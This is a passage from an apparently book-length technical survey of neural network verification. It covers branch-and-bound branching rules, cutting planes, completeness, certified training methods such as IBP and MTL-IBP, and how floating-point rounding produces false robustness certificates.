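A poor split leaves the verifier with two cases, each about as hard as the original. Near the root, such a split doubles most of the remaining work. Measuring the effect of every possible split would take far too long, so verifiers use *branching rules* to estimate it.

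BaBSR, a widely used branching rule, scores each unstable neuron by estimating how much splitting it would improve the bound, then picks the neuron with the highest score. The score comes from a formula and requires no new bound computation. Filtered smart branching (FSB) uses BaBSR only to shortlist candidates. It then computes bounds for both halves of each candidate split and picks the split with the largest improvement.

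Wang and colleagues ran β-CROWN with each rule and left the rest of the verifier unchanged:

| Network | Branches, BaBSR | Branches, FSB | Seconds, BaBSR | Seconds, FSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 509,609 | 208,018 | 226 | 118 |
| Wide | 217,691 | 116,913 | 118 | 78 |
| Deep | 205 | 41 | 6.1 | 5.7 |

FSB roughly halved the number of branches on Base and Wide, and cut the time by a half on Base and a third on Wide. On Deep it removed four-fifths of the branches but saved only 7% of the time. The trees there were already small, so fixed work such as computing the root bounds probably took up most of the time.

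Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, treat FSB as a one-step lookahead and extend it to two steps. For each candidate, their method simulates the split, then a further split inside each half, and scores the result. In the Marabou version, the score counts how many other neurons the split fixes. If it fixes a neurons in one half and b in the other, the score is

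ab/(a + b + 1)

This formula gives higher scores to balanced splits, because a lopsided split leaves one half almost as hard as before. Fixing five neurons in each half scores 25/11 ≈ 2.3, while fixing nine in one half and one in the other scores 9/11 ≈ 0.8.

The simulations can also reveal facts that hold without any split. If a neuron's input is non-negative in both halves of a simulated split, it is non-negative in the whole case, so the verifier can fix the neuron as active. Davis and colleagues fix neurons this way in Marabou but not in α,β-CROWN, the tool built around β-CROWN, where tighter bounds on one neuron can loosen the bounds on later ones.

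Because lookahead takes so long, they apply it only near the root and then return to the ordinary rule. On one hard query, Marabou's time fell from 538 to 66 seconds. On an easy one, it rose from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds. Results over whole benchmarks were mixed:

- On specifications built from activation patterns, Marabou with BaBSR solved 47 of 235 queries with lookahead and 30 without.
- On networks used inside computer systems, Marabou with its own branching rule solved 94 of 120 instead of 82.
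- On four groups of 500 queries about digit classifiers, the number solved changed by between −3 and +11.
- In α,β-CROWN, lookahead saved about 15 to 24% of the time on queries that needed branching, and solved two more.

The first of these gains may be partly due to tuning. When Davis and colleagues changed a depth setting from 5 to 4 or 6, the number of solved queries dropped from 47 to 36, which is still more than the 30 solved without lookahead. The improvement in α,β-CROWN is smaller but more consistent, and the setting made little difference there.

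### Cutting planes from a solver

A cutting plane tightens the relaxation itself, which better branching does not do, and one cut can help in every case of the tree. On the two-input network, the inequality a₁ + a₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 1 from the previous section is such a cut. It lowers the root bound from 3 to 2, so the loop proves y < 2.5 without splitting.

GCP-CROWN, the method of *General Cutting Planes*, gives each cut a multiplier, just as β-CROWN does for each split constraint. The cuts may combine neurons from any layers and may include the variables δ that integer programming uses for the phases. An integer-programming solver with its own branching switched off finds the cuts on the CPU while the GPU runs the main loop. The loop adds new cuts as they arrive, so it never waits for the solver. It takes the easiest open cases first, leaving the hard ones until stronger cuts are available.

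The comparison with β-CROWN used the same 300 properties, the same branching rule and the same limit of one hour:

| Network | Branches, no cuts | Branches, cuts | Seconds, no cuts | Seconds, cuts | Timeouts, no cuts | Timeouts, cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 208,018 | 2,581 | 118 | 4.1 | 3% | 0% |
| Wide | 116,913 | 2,095 | 78 | 3.0 | 2% | 0% |
| Deep | 41 | 111 | 5.7 | 3.9 | 0% | 0% |

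*General Cutting Planes* counts each timeout as 3,600 seconds. If the β-CROWN averages do the same, the three timeouts on Base account for 108 seconds of the 118-second average, and the other 97 properties took about 10 seconds each on average. That would mean the cuts mainly helped with a few very hard properties. The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the cuts, because the order of the cases changed too and the figures without cuts come from the 2021 paper. On Deep, the version with cuts was faster even though it used more branches.

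An integer-programming solver run alone with tight neuron bounds needed only 8,523 branches on Base but took 336 seconds on average. It generated strong cuts but computed bounds slowly. GCP-CROWN combined the solver's cuts with fast bound computation and did better than either approach alone.

### Cuts from closed cases

Integer-programming solvers are too slow to find useful cuts for large networks. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, take cuts from the search tree instead, in a method called BICCOS. Each closed case proves that a certain combination of phases contains no counterexample. Let δᵢ be 1 if neuron i is active and 0 if it is inactive. The cut that excludes the combination is

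(sum of δᵢ over the neurons fixed as active) − (sum of δᵢ over those fixed as inactive) ≤ (number fixed as active) − 1

For example, if the closed case had neurons 1 and 3 inactive, the cut is δ₁ + δ₃ ≥ 1, which requires at least one of them to be active.

As it stands, this cut doesn't help in the search tree that produced it, because every other open case differs from the closed one in at least one of the split neurons and so already satisfies the cut. Zhou and colleagues therefore try to shorten each cut. They drop the splits that contributed least to the bound, check whether the remaining splits still close the case, and repeat until the check fails.

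In the two-input network, suppose the verifier splits on z₂ first and later closes the case z₂ ≥ 0, z₁ ≤ 0. The cut is δ₂ − δ₁ ≤ 0. Without the split on z₂, the bound for z₁ ≤ 0 is still 2, which is below 2.5, so the cut becomes the shorter δ₁ ≥ 1, which also applies in the half where z₂ ≤ 0.

Two further changes help BICCOS find cuts that involve few neurons early. It explores the tree level by level, because cases near the root have few splits. Before the main search, it also grows several small trees that split on different neurons and share their cuts. For y ≥ 2.5, one tree could split on z₁ and find δ₁ ≥ 1, and another could split on z₂ and find δ₂ ≥ 1. Together, the two cuts leave only the case with both neurons active, where y = 2x₁ ≤ 2.

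Zhou and colleagues reran the earlier methods with the same branch-and-bound code and the same branching rule. The last column counts the properties for which no attack had found a counterexample, so no verifier could prove more:

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | With solver cuts | BICCOS | At most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 25 | 26 | 29 |
| CIFAR-100 (2024) | 119 | 119 | 125 | 168 |
| TinyImageNet (2024) | 135 | 134 | 140 | 157 |

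Solver cuts helped on the small networks of oval22 but not on the two benchmarks with large networks. BICCOS verified five or six more properties on each of those two. Its average time fell from 29 to 14 seconds on TinyImageNet but rose from 23 to 60 seconds on oval22. Zhou and colleagues attribute such increases to newly solved properties, which tend to take longer than the old average. The shared small trees helped most on a harder CIFAR-10 network, where they raised the share of certified images to 54.5%, compared with 47.5% for β-CROWN and 49% for solver cuts. Because attacks succeeded on the other images, at most 65% could be certified.

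### Conflict clauses and domain clipping

A conflict clause records the same information as a BICCOS cut. When the branch z₁ ≤ 0 closes for the query y ≥ 2.5, a SAT solver learns the clause p₁, "neuron 1 is active", and BICCOS learns δ₁ ≥ 1. A longer clause such as p₁ ∨ p₃ has no effect until the solver makes one of the two neurons inactive, and it then forces the other to be active. The corresponding cut, δ₁ + δ₃ ≥ 1, also restricts the relaxation before either neuron is fixed, for example by ruling out points with δ₁ = δ₃ = 0.3. However, each cut adds a multiplier to every bound computation, whereas a solver can apply a clause without any arithmetic on the network.

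Like Planet, NeuralSAT learns clauses from conflicts and uses a relaxation of the network to check the chosen phases. In their description of the tool, which Kaulen and colleagues reproduce, the NeuralSAT team emphasise that it runs on the competition's varied benchmarks without parameter tuning, but they do not report how much the learned clauses contribute.

*Domain clipping* shrinks a case instead of excluding it. Any counterexample with y ≥ 2.5 must have x₁ ≥ 0.5, because the root bound is y ≤ x₁ + 2, so the verifier can cut away three quarters of the input square. On the remaining strip, bound propagation alone gives a bound of 2.4, which Planet's method reached in the previous section with four extra linear programs.

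α,β-CROWN gained a framework of this kind, called Clip-and-Verify, in 2025. It removes parts of cases that cannot contain a counterexample and tightens the hidden bounds, with both input splits and neuron splits. The team told Kaulen and colleagues that it reduced problem size and total running time by over 50% when verifying neural Lyapunov functions, which certify that a controlled system is stable. That is the team's own figure, and it covers a single application.

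### When the loop is complete

If N neurons are unstable at the root, each path in the tree has at most N neuron splits, and at most 2ᴺ cases have every phase fixed. The loop therefore ends if it can settle each of these fully split cases.

A fully split case is a linear program. The verifier must find the exact maximum of the output over the inputs that satisfy the split constraints, and detect when no input satisfies them. If the maximum reaches the threshold, the input that attains it is a real counterexample, because no relaxation is left. If the maximum stays below the threshold, the verifier can rule the case out.

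CROWN alone does not meet these conditions. For the property y > −1, CROWN's standard slopes give a bound of −2 at the root, so the loop splits and reaches the case with both neurons active. The bound there is also −2, and no neuron is left to split, so the loop cannot prove the property even though it is true. Earlier verifiers called a linear-programming solver in this situation.

Wang and colleagues prove that β-CROWN needs no such solver. Once every phase is fixed, only the multipliers remain to be optimised. The bound is then a concave function of the multipliers, so any local maximum is global, and gradient steps with suitable step lengths converge to the exact answer.

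Multipliers also reveal empty cases. Suppose x₁ is restricted to values between 0.5 and 1. Both neurons can still be inactive individually but not together, since z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ is at least 1. In the impossible case, the computed output is 0, and with both multipliers equal to β the upper bound becomes

y ≤ 0 − βz₁ − βz₂ = −2βx₁ ≤ −β

As β grows, this bound falls below any threshold, so the verifier can close the case. If the verifier stops the gradient steps too early, it may split an empty case instead of closing it, which wastes time but does not make the verifier unsound.

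### Smooth activation functions

Fixing the phase of a ReLU makes it linear, but no finite number of splits does the same for a sigmoid. A verifier can divide a sigmoid's input range into shorter intervals and relax the curve on each one, which shrinks the gap between the curve and its bounding lines but never reduces it to zero.

The loop may run forever, even on a network with two sigmoid neurons. Suppose the output is σ(x) + σ(−x), which equals 1 for every x, and the property is that the output never exceeds 1. On any interval of positive length, each neuron's upper line lies on or above its curve, so the two lines add up to at least 1. They could add up to 1 everywhere only if both lines matched their curves, which is impossible because the curves are not straight. The bound therefore exceeds 1 on every interval, however short, and the interval remains open.

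The loop succeeds quickly when there is a small margin. Eight equal intervals are enough to prove that the output is at most 1.001 for x between −1 and 1. The bound on each interval is below 1.0008 if we use the straight line between the endpoints where a curve bends upwards and the tangent at the midpoint where it bends downwards.

Splitting is therefore still useful for smooth networks, and *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes that verifiers have applied it to them successfully. α,β-CROWN does this with GenBaB, an extension that supports general nonlinear functions. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that completeness is difficult to guarantee for activation functions without linear pieces. A branch-and-bound loop that always terminated with the right answer would verify these networks exactly, and nobody knows whether an algorithm that does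 so exists.

### What a timeout means

The completeness proof allows for 2ᴺ cases, too many for any verifier to examine when a network has hundreds of unstable neurons. Wang and colleagues observe that in most real runs their verifier either finishes or times out before it has split every unstable neuron. Their loop also stops if the list of open cases exceeds a memory limit.

If the loop stops early, the largest bound among the current leaves of the tree is still sound. For example, if time runs out on the two-input network after the split on z₁, the leaves have bounds of 2 and 3. The verifier has then proved only y ≤ 3, as it had at the root, so it must answer "unknown" for y < 2.5. A complete verifier stopped early therefore behaves like an incomplete one. Ladner and colleagues report that a timeout and an "unknown" both score zero in the competition.

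The early bound can still be better than that of a verifier designed to be incomplete. Wang and colleagues stopped β-CROWN early and compared it on 1,000 images per network with CROWN and with PRIMA, which relaxes several neurons together. The table gives the percentage of images that each method certified, and the percentage that an attack failed to break:

| Network | CROWN | PRIMA | β-CROWN, stopped early | Attack failed |
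|---|---|---|---|---|
| digits, five layers of 100 | 16.0 | 51.0 | 69.9 | 84.2 |
| digits, large convolutional | 71.1 | 77.5 | 79.3 | 80.4 |
| colour images, large convolutional | 42.1 | 48.3 | 51.6 | 55.0 |
| colour images, residual | 24.1 | 24.8 | 24.8 | 24.8 |

β-CROWN also took less time than PRIMA on all four networks, for example 15 seconds per image instead of 176 on the large convolutional network for colour images. Each of its cases is subject to the barrier for relaxing one neuron at a time, but examining many cases more than made up for the looser bounds. On the residual network, β-CROWN certified every image that survived the attack. On the smallest digit network, 14.3% of the images remained undecided, although the method would settle every one of them given unlimited time.

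## Training networks that are easier to verify

The verifiers described so far take the network as given, but a developer can also train a network to be easier to verify, because the weights determine which neurons are unstable and how loose the fast bounds are. Branch and bound may need 2ᴺ cases for N unstable neurons, but stable neurons add none. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) therefore expect a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them unstable, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs, all unstable.

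A benchmark in the 2026 competition supports this reasoning. Ladner and colleagues describe a program, Relusplitter, that makes properties harder to verify by adding unstable neurons without changing the function the network computes. For example, a neuron whose input z stays between 0.1 and 1.4 is always active and outputs z. The expression 1 + ReLU(z − 1) − ReLU(1 − z) also equals z, but both of its ReLUs are unstable.

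A developer can train a particular network to be easier to verify, although verification remains NP-hard in the worst case, even for heavily restricted networks.

### Training on interval bounds

Training lowers a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples. Suppose class k is correct for an example, and let mⱼ be a lower bound on yₖ − yⱼ over all permitted perturbations. The *verified loss* puts these lower bounds into the usual cross-entropy formula:

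verified loss = ln(1 + sum of e^(−mⱼ) over all j ≠ k)

No permitted perturbation can cause a larger loss than this. If every mⱼ is positive, the bounds prove that the network is robust at this example. *Interval bound propagation* (IBP) training, introduced in 2018, computes the mⱼ with interval arithmetic. According to *CTBENCH*, a standardised comparison of such methods by Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), an IBP training step takes about twice as long as an ordinary one.

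To see what this does to a network, suppose a classifier gives the correct class a constant score of 2.5 and the other class the output y of the two-input network. Interval arithmetic gives y ≤ 4, so m = −1.5 and the verified loss is 1.70. Training could lower the loss by shrinking the weights on x₂:

z₁ = x₁ + 0.2x₂

z₂ = x₁ − 0.2x₂

The interval bound is now 2.4, so m = 0.1 and the loss is 0.64. Interval bounds alone now prove y < 2.5, which previously required a split or a tighter relaxation. The output is now x₁ + max(|x₁|, 0.2|x₂|). Its maximum is still 2, so the worst case is easier to bound but unchanged. The output at (0, 1) has also fallen from 1 to 0.2, which reduces accuracy if the old value was correct.

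Training on the full tolerance ε from the start is unstable, so developers raise ε gradually from 0. The original method also minimized a blended loss, κ·(ordinary loss) + (1 − κ)·(verified loss), and lowered κ from 1 to 0 during training. Later work dropped the blend. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) found that dropping it was a mistake and that IBP gives better results when the ordinary loss keeps more weight for longer.

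### Penalising unstable neurons

Xiao and colleagues target the unstable neurons directly. For each ReLU with input bounds l and u, they add a penalty to the loss:

−tanh(1 + u·l)

The product u·l is negative exactly when the neuron is unstable. In the two-input network, l = −2 and u = 2 give a penalty of 0.995, while an always-active neuron with l = 0.1 and u = 1.4 gets −0.81. Counting unstable neurons would not work as a penalty, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the count the same, so its gradient is usually zero. The bounds l and u come from interval arithmetic, which may classify a stable neuron as unstable but never an unstable neuron as stable.

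Their 2018 experiments used an integer-programming verifier. For a digit classifier trained on attacked images, with tolerance 0.1, it proved robustness for only 19 of 100 images when given an hour for each. Penalising large weights and setting very small ones to zero raised the share to 89%, with a limit of two minutes per image. Adding the stability penalty then made verification 4 to 13 times faster on digit classifiers and reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A heavier penalty left 16% as many unstable neurons and made verification 65 times faster, but reduced accuracy by a full percentage point.

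The losses were larger on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. At a tolerance of 8/255 (8 steps on the usual 0-to-255 pixel scale), the penalty raised the share of images with a robustness proof from 7% to 20%, but accuracy fell from 51% to 40% and the share of images that withstood an attack fell from 31% to 27%. The network trained with the penalty may therefore be less robust, even though it has more proofs.

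### Combining attacks with bounds

*Adversarial training* uses the loss at the worst input that an attack such as PGD finds. The true worst-case loss is at least this value and at most the verified loss. For the two-input network with its original weights, the true worst-case loss is 0.47 and the verified loss is 1.70. An attack that reaches (1, 0) finds the true value, but one that gets stuck where y = 0 gives 0.08.

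Newer methods combine the two. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average:

w·(verified loss) + (1 − w)·(attack loss)

SABR runs an attack, then computes interval bounds over a small box around the input it found, for instance one tenth as wide as the permitted region. Neither loss is a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low value during training doesn't prove that the network is robust. The final certificates are still sound because a separate verifier checks the finished network.

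### Accuracy, certificates and time

Mao and colleagues trained the same seven-layer convolutional architecture with each method and ran a complete verifier for up to 1,000 seconds per image. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. For CIFAR-10 at tolerance 2/255, the results were:

| Training | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Correct and attack failed | Verification time, all images |
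|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 91.3% | – | – | – |
| on attacked images (PGD) | 88.7% | about 0 | 72.4% | – |
| IBP | 67.5% | 56.0% | 56.1% | 36 hours |
| SABR | 77.9% | 63.6% | 65.6% | 44 hours |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 64.4% | 67.7% | 75 hours |

The network trained on attacked images withstood more attacks than any of the certifiably trained ones, and it may be the most robust. But the "about 0" means the verifier timed out on each of the first ten images. At that rate, checking all 10,000 images would take almost four months. The ordinary network would probably be even harder to verify, since ordinary training left the most unstable neurons.

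The attack and the verifier together leave only about 0.1% of the images undecided for the IBP network, but its accuracy is 24 points lower than that of an ordinarily trained network. Training with the mixed losses recovers about half of that gap and also increases the number of certified images.

*Veriphi* (Deshmukh, Savin and Arya, 2026) reports the opposite ranking on CIFAR-10, with negligible certification after IBP training and 94% after adversarial training "at small perturbations". The two results need not conflict, because few neurons are unstable in any network when the tolerance is small enough. Weaker tuning may also have played a part, since *Veriphi*'s IBP digit classifier reached only 78%, compared with 94% or more in CTBENCH.

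The accuracy cost depends heavily on the data and the tolerance. The next table compares ordinary training with MTL-IBP, using the CTBENCH networks and newer ones of the same type that Ladner and colleagues list in the 2026 competition report:

| Data and tolerance | Ordinary accuracy | CTBENCH: accuracy / certified | 2026: accuracy / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| digits, 0.1 | 99.5% | 99.2% / 98.4% | – |
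| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.3% | 78.8% / 64.4% | 83.5% / 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.3% | 54.3% / 35.4% | 57.2% / 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes), 1/255 | 48.0% | 36.0% / 27.7% | 41.2% / 27.8% |

On digits, training for easier verification barely reduces accuracy. On the other data sets, the newer networks gained three to five points of accuracy, but certified accuracy hardly changed except at a perturbation radius of 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues likewise found little progress at 8/255, where well-tuned IBP reaches 35.35% certified accuracy, about the same as the newest methods.

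They also criticise the common practice of choosing the training settings that give the best results on the test images. When they chose the settings on separate images, every method did worse on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Published figures, including CTBENCH's, are therefore probably somewhat too high.

### Which verifier the trained network needs

IBP and the mixed losses make verification easier in different ways. On the same CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255, Mao and colleagues compared the complete verifier with two fast methods, intervals alone and a version of CROWN that uses interval bounds for the hidden layers. The table gives the certified accuracy with each, along with lower and upper estimates of the share of unstable neurons:

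| Training | Unstable neurons | Intervals | Intervals and CROWN | Complete verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 1.0–1.3% | 54.2% | 54.6% | 56.0% |
| SABR | 1.4–2.8% | 12.1% | 44.8% | 63.6% |
| MTL-IBP | 1.5–3.4% | 0.6% | 23.3% | 64.4% |

Interval bounds, the fastest to compute, certify almost as much as a complete search after IBP training, but almost nothing after MTL-IBP training. Most certificates for MTL-IBP networks depend on branch and bound, which is feasible because few neurons are unstable, but takes longer.

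This has made verification a bottleneck for certified training. Across the six networks behind the competition benchmark, α,β-CROWN timed out after 1,000 seconds on 2,994 of 60,000 images. A wider CIFAR-10 network had the most timeouts, on 14% of the images. It was more accurate than the standard one at 2/255 (85.4% against 83.5%) but had lower certified accuracy (60.3% against 66.0%). The timeouts could explain the entire gap in certified accuracy.

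Kaulen and colleagues argue that researchers should train networks that are quick to verify rather than keep raising time limits to certify a few more images. When they cut the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds, verifying their MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 208 hours instead of 1,311, and nearly the same training settings came out best.

### Why looser bounds can train better networks

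*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) reports that IBP training often works better than training with CROWN or zonotopes, although both give tighter bounds. This is surprising because CROWN certifies more images than intervals do on a fixed, ordinarily trained network.

*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) summarises the usual explanation. Gradient steps work best when the loss changes smoothly with the weights, but with tighter relaxations the loss can jump, bend sharply or react strongly to small changes.

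CROWN's standard slopes can produce such a jump. On the original two-input network, they give a lower bound of −2 on y. Subtracting 0.01 from each neuron's input makes |l| slightly larger than u, so the lower slope switches from 1 to 0 and the lower bound jumps to 0. A gradient computed just before the switch does not reflect this jump. The interval bounds change only slightly, from 0 and 4 to 0 and 3.98.

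Smoothing the loss with Gaussian noise is one proposed remedy, but Mao and colleagues still regard intervals as the most effective relaxation for training.

Training with loose bounds also restricts what the network can compute, because the verified loss falls only if the network's weights make the intervals tight. In CTBENCH, the networks with the highest certified accuracy at small tolerances were those whose interval bounds remained loosest. There was no such clear relation at large tolerances. The best values of the loss weight w for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 fit this pattern, at 0.01 for a tolerance of 2/255 and 0.5 for 8/255. The mixed losses keep the smooth interval computation but reduce its influence where a little is enough.

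The paradox also depends on tuning. In experiments by Kaulen and colleagues, CROWN-IBP, which trains with the combination of intervals and CROWN described above, reached 60.9% certified accuracy at 2/255, five points above their best result for plain IBP. Its standard accuracy was also higher. At 8/255, plain IBP still had the higher certified accuracy, by about one point.

### Networks already in use

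Certified training produces a new network, and the certificate for that network does not cover one that is already deployed. The fast bounds often fail on already deployed networks. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) notes that intervals work reasonably well after robust training but ultimately fail to certify ordinarily trained networks. Even a network trained for one certification method can be hard to certify with another. Xiao and colleagues cite an experiment in which each of two methods was much less effective on a network trained for the other.

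"Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability" treats training and verification as one design problem, which it calls *co-design*. A developer who needs a proof and controls the training can deploy the network that has been verified. The paper's techniques work with any training procedure and should help any exact verifier, so the network isn't tied to a single certification method. But the developer has to accept some loss of accuracy and test the new network from scratch.

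Pruning is a smaller intervention, because a developer can apply it to a finished network. Xiao and colleagues replace a ReLU with zero if it is active on fewer than 10% of the training images, and with the identity if it is inactive on fewer than 10%. This hardly changed the accuracy of a digit classifier. The certificate covers only the pruned network, so the developer has to deploy that one. An outside auditor who is not allowed to alter the network has to rely on the verifiers described in earlier sections.

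## Machine arithmetic, wrong answers and checkable proofs

Linear real arithmetic describes networks that compute with exact real numbers. Deployed networks round the result of almost every operation, and so do most verifiers. A verifier can therefore wrongly report that a property holds, even when its algorithm is sound in exact arithmetic.

### How rounding changes a sum

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent. Single precision, the usual format for neural networks, keeps 24 binary digits, and double precision keeps 53. After each operation, the computer rounds the result to a nearby number that the format can represent.

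Single precision can represent 16,777,216, which is 2²⁴, but not 16,777,217. The result of a short sum can therefore depend on the precision and on the order of operations, as Szász and colleagues illustrate with sums like this one:

| Calculation | Single precision | Double precision |
|---|---|---|
| (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 | 0 | 1 |
| (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 | 1 | 1 |

The exact answer is 1. A neuron may add hundreds of products, in an order that depends on the software library, the processor and the number of inputs processed together. On parallel hardware, the order can change between runs.

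Rounding can also break a property that holds for real numbers. The activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x grows. But Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) point out in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that in single precision it returns 0.9375 for x = 15 and about 0.9374999 for the slightly larger x = 15.000003.

In the two-input network, single-precision rounding changes the output by less than 0.000001. The true maximum output is 2, so y < 2.5 still holds when a computer runs the network. Rounding matters when a property holds with almost no margin, or when a network's weights make the errors large.

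### Two places where rounding enters

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) distinguishes rounding in the verifier's computation from rounding in the network's execution. Careless rounding in the verifier may make an upper bound slightly too low, so that the verifier proves something false about the real-valued network. Exact fractions prevent this error, but they don't account for rounding in the deployed network, which computes a different function from the one the verifier analysed.

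Szász and colleagues call a verifier *theoretically sound* if its bounds always contain the real-valued output, and *practically sound* if they contain every output the deployed network can produce. Murray says that α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV assume real arithmetic for both the network and their own computation.

### How often guarantees failed

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, were the first to look systematically for false guarantees of this kind. They tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on integer programming, on one classifier for digits and one for small colour images. For each classifier they used 32 images and five implementations of its network, giving 320 cases. In 82 cases, they found an input that the running network misclassified although MIPVerify had ruled out any such input.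 A fast convolution algorithm with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82.

Jia and Rinard chose inputs at the edge of what MIPVerify could prove, so this failure rate of 26% does not apply to ordinary images. The looser verifier CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original digit images and none of those edge inputs. Its looseness acted as a safety margin, but an unreliable one, because CROWN also gave a false guarantee for a network built to produce one.

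Szász and colleagues tested ten configurations of eight verifiers on digit classifiers whose behaviour depends on the computing environment. With the same weights, such a classifier was right on 98.11% of test images in some environments and on 0.11% in others. In one setup, processing ten images at a time instead of one was enough to switch it. A verifier passed a test if it refused to certify any of 100 images:

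| What the classifier's behaviour depends on | Configurations that passed |
|---|---|
| precision | 0 of 10 |
| order of addition, easy test | 10 of 10 |
| order of addition, harder test | 4 of 10 |
| order of addition, hardest test | 0 of 10 |

The hardest classifier did not misbehave in any of the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried. They still count the certificates as failures, because nobody can list in advance every order of operations that a complex environment might use.

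Murray examined whether a very cautious method escapes the problem. *Lipschitz-based certification* accepts an image as robust if the winning class leads every rival by more than L·ε, where ε is the tolerance and L is an upper limit on how fast the lead can change. Because L must hold for all inputs, it is usually much too high, which leaves room for error. The certifier Murray tested also had formally verified code and computed with exact fractions.

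Murray still found 30 false certificates for each of three image classifiers, but only at tolerances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual tolerances, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search around the certified test images found none. After Murray manipulated the weights, which lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, the search refuted 0.25% of the certificates for digits, 2.5% for images of clothing and 7.9% for CIFAR-10. The true shares may be higher, since the search can miss counterexamples.

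For honestly trained networks, rounding seems to threaten mainly borderline guarantees. The danger is greater when someone uses a verifier to vet a network from an untrusted supplier, because the supplier controls the weights.

### Outward rounding

A verifier can protect its own bounds from rounding errors by *outward rounding*, which rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. In single precision, 16,777,216 + 1 becomes the interval from 16,777,216 to 16,777,218. Subtracting 16,777,216 leaves the interval from 0 to 2, which contains both the exact answer, 1, and the rounded answer, 0.

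If the verifier subtracts first, every step is exact and the interval contains only the number 1. This is correct for real numbers, but a network that adds in the other order returns 0. Szász and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Interval bounds with outward rounding always contain the real-valued result, and they contain the deployed result if the verifier follows the network's order of computation. When that order is unknown or varies, the bounds may exclude the deployed result. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard.

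In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot ran several verifiers on nine queries from SAT ReLU, a benchmark with known answers, for up to five minutes each and with attacks switched off where a tool had them. One of the verifiers, PyRAT, rounds outward on ordinary processors but not on graphics processors, because the library it uses there can't control the direction of rounding. PyRAT's sound mode answered one query, while its graphics-processor mode answered three, two of them incorrectly.

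α,β-CROWN's default branch and bound also returned "holds" for two queries that have counterexamples. It had answered the whole benchmark correctly in the 2025 competition, where it used attacks and an integer-programming solver. Tsao and Talbot's own solver, JET, rounds outward on both kinds of processor. It made no mistakes but settled only two queries, whereas NeuralSAT settled eight without an error. Nine queries are too few to rank the tools.

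The benchmark is unusually sensitive to rounding. Its networks encode 3SAT formulas, and a counterexample must make one output at most 0. That output is never negative, so every counterexample makes it exactly 0, and a tiny error in a bound can rule out the counterexample.

### Allowing for the network's rounding errors

Murray's own method also accounts for rounding in the network. No Lipschitz constant can cover this rounding, because it can make the output jump however close two inputs are. Murray keeps the real-valued network's constant L and adds an allowance E for the largest rounding error near the image. The winning class's lead must then exceed L·ε + E.

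The table gives the percentage of test images that each method certified and the network classified correctly. "Measured" means that Murray tightened the allowance by also running the network in double precision before deployment. DeepPoly, which computes the same bounds as CROWN, serves as a comparison:

| Images | Murray, real arithmetic | Murray, single precision | Murray, measured | DeepPoly, real arithmetic | DeepPoly, single precision |
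|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| digits | 95.4 | 95.2 | 95.3 | 97.1 | 96.7 |
| clothing | 79.5 | 78.5 | 79.1 | 49.4 | 17.5 |
| characters, 62 classes | 75.4 | 74.5 | 75.0 | 74.5 | 52.1 |
| characters, 47 classes | 71.3 | 68.3 | 70.1 | 54.5 | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.0 | 17.0 | 27.5 | 41.3 | 3.0 |

DeepPoly's single-precision figures overstate its performance, because the modified version that Murray used leaves out part of the rounding error. The two methods also measure distance differently, so each method's own loss is more informative than a comparison between the two. DeepPoly adds an allowance for rounding error at every multiplication, which builds up through the layers, while Murray's method adds one allowance at the end. Murray's method took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop processor, compared with 92 to 547 for DeepPoly on a graphics processor.

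CIFAR-10 loses the most because its inputs are large compared with the tolerance, and rounding errors grow with the size of the inputs. With sound accounting, both methods kept all their certificates in double precision, but neither certified any images in half precision.

Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the program that issues the certificates is unverified Python. The theory assumes standard floating-point operations, so it doesn't cover hardware that merges several operations into one.

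### Verifying the program itself

Software verifiers reason about floating-point code in languages such as C, so one could apply them directly to the program that runs the network. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 C programs with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly, so about one in five of their answers was wrong. They left most programs undecided.

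Most of the verifiers could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Supplying explicit code for mathematical functions such as tanh hardly helped. The tools improved considerably between 2023 and 2024, after the release of an earlier version of the benchmark, but they are not yet a practical way to verify whole networks.

### The complexity of exact machine arithmetic

Many devices run *quantised* networks, which use numbers with few bits, often eight. The numbers are typically *fixed-point*, meaning integers divided by a fixed power of two. A verifier can model this arithmetic exactly, including the rounding. Jia and Rinard suggest quantisation as one way to make the deployed network match the verified one.

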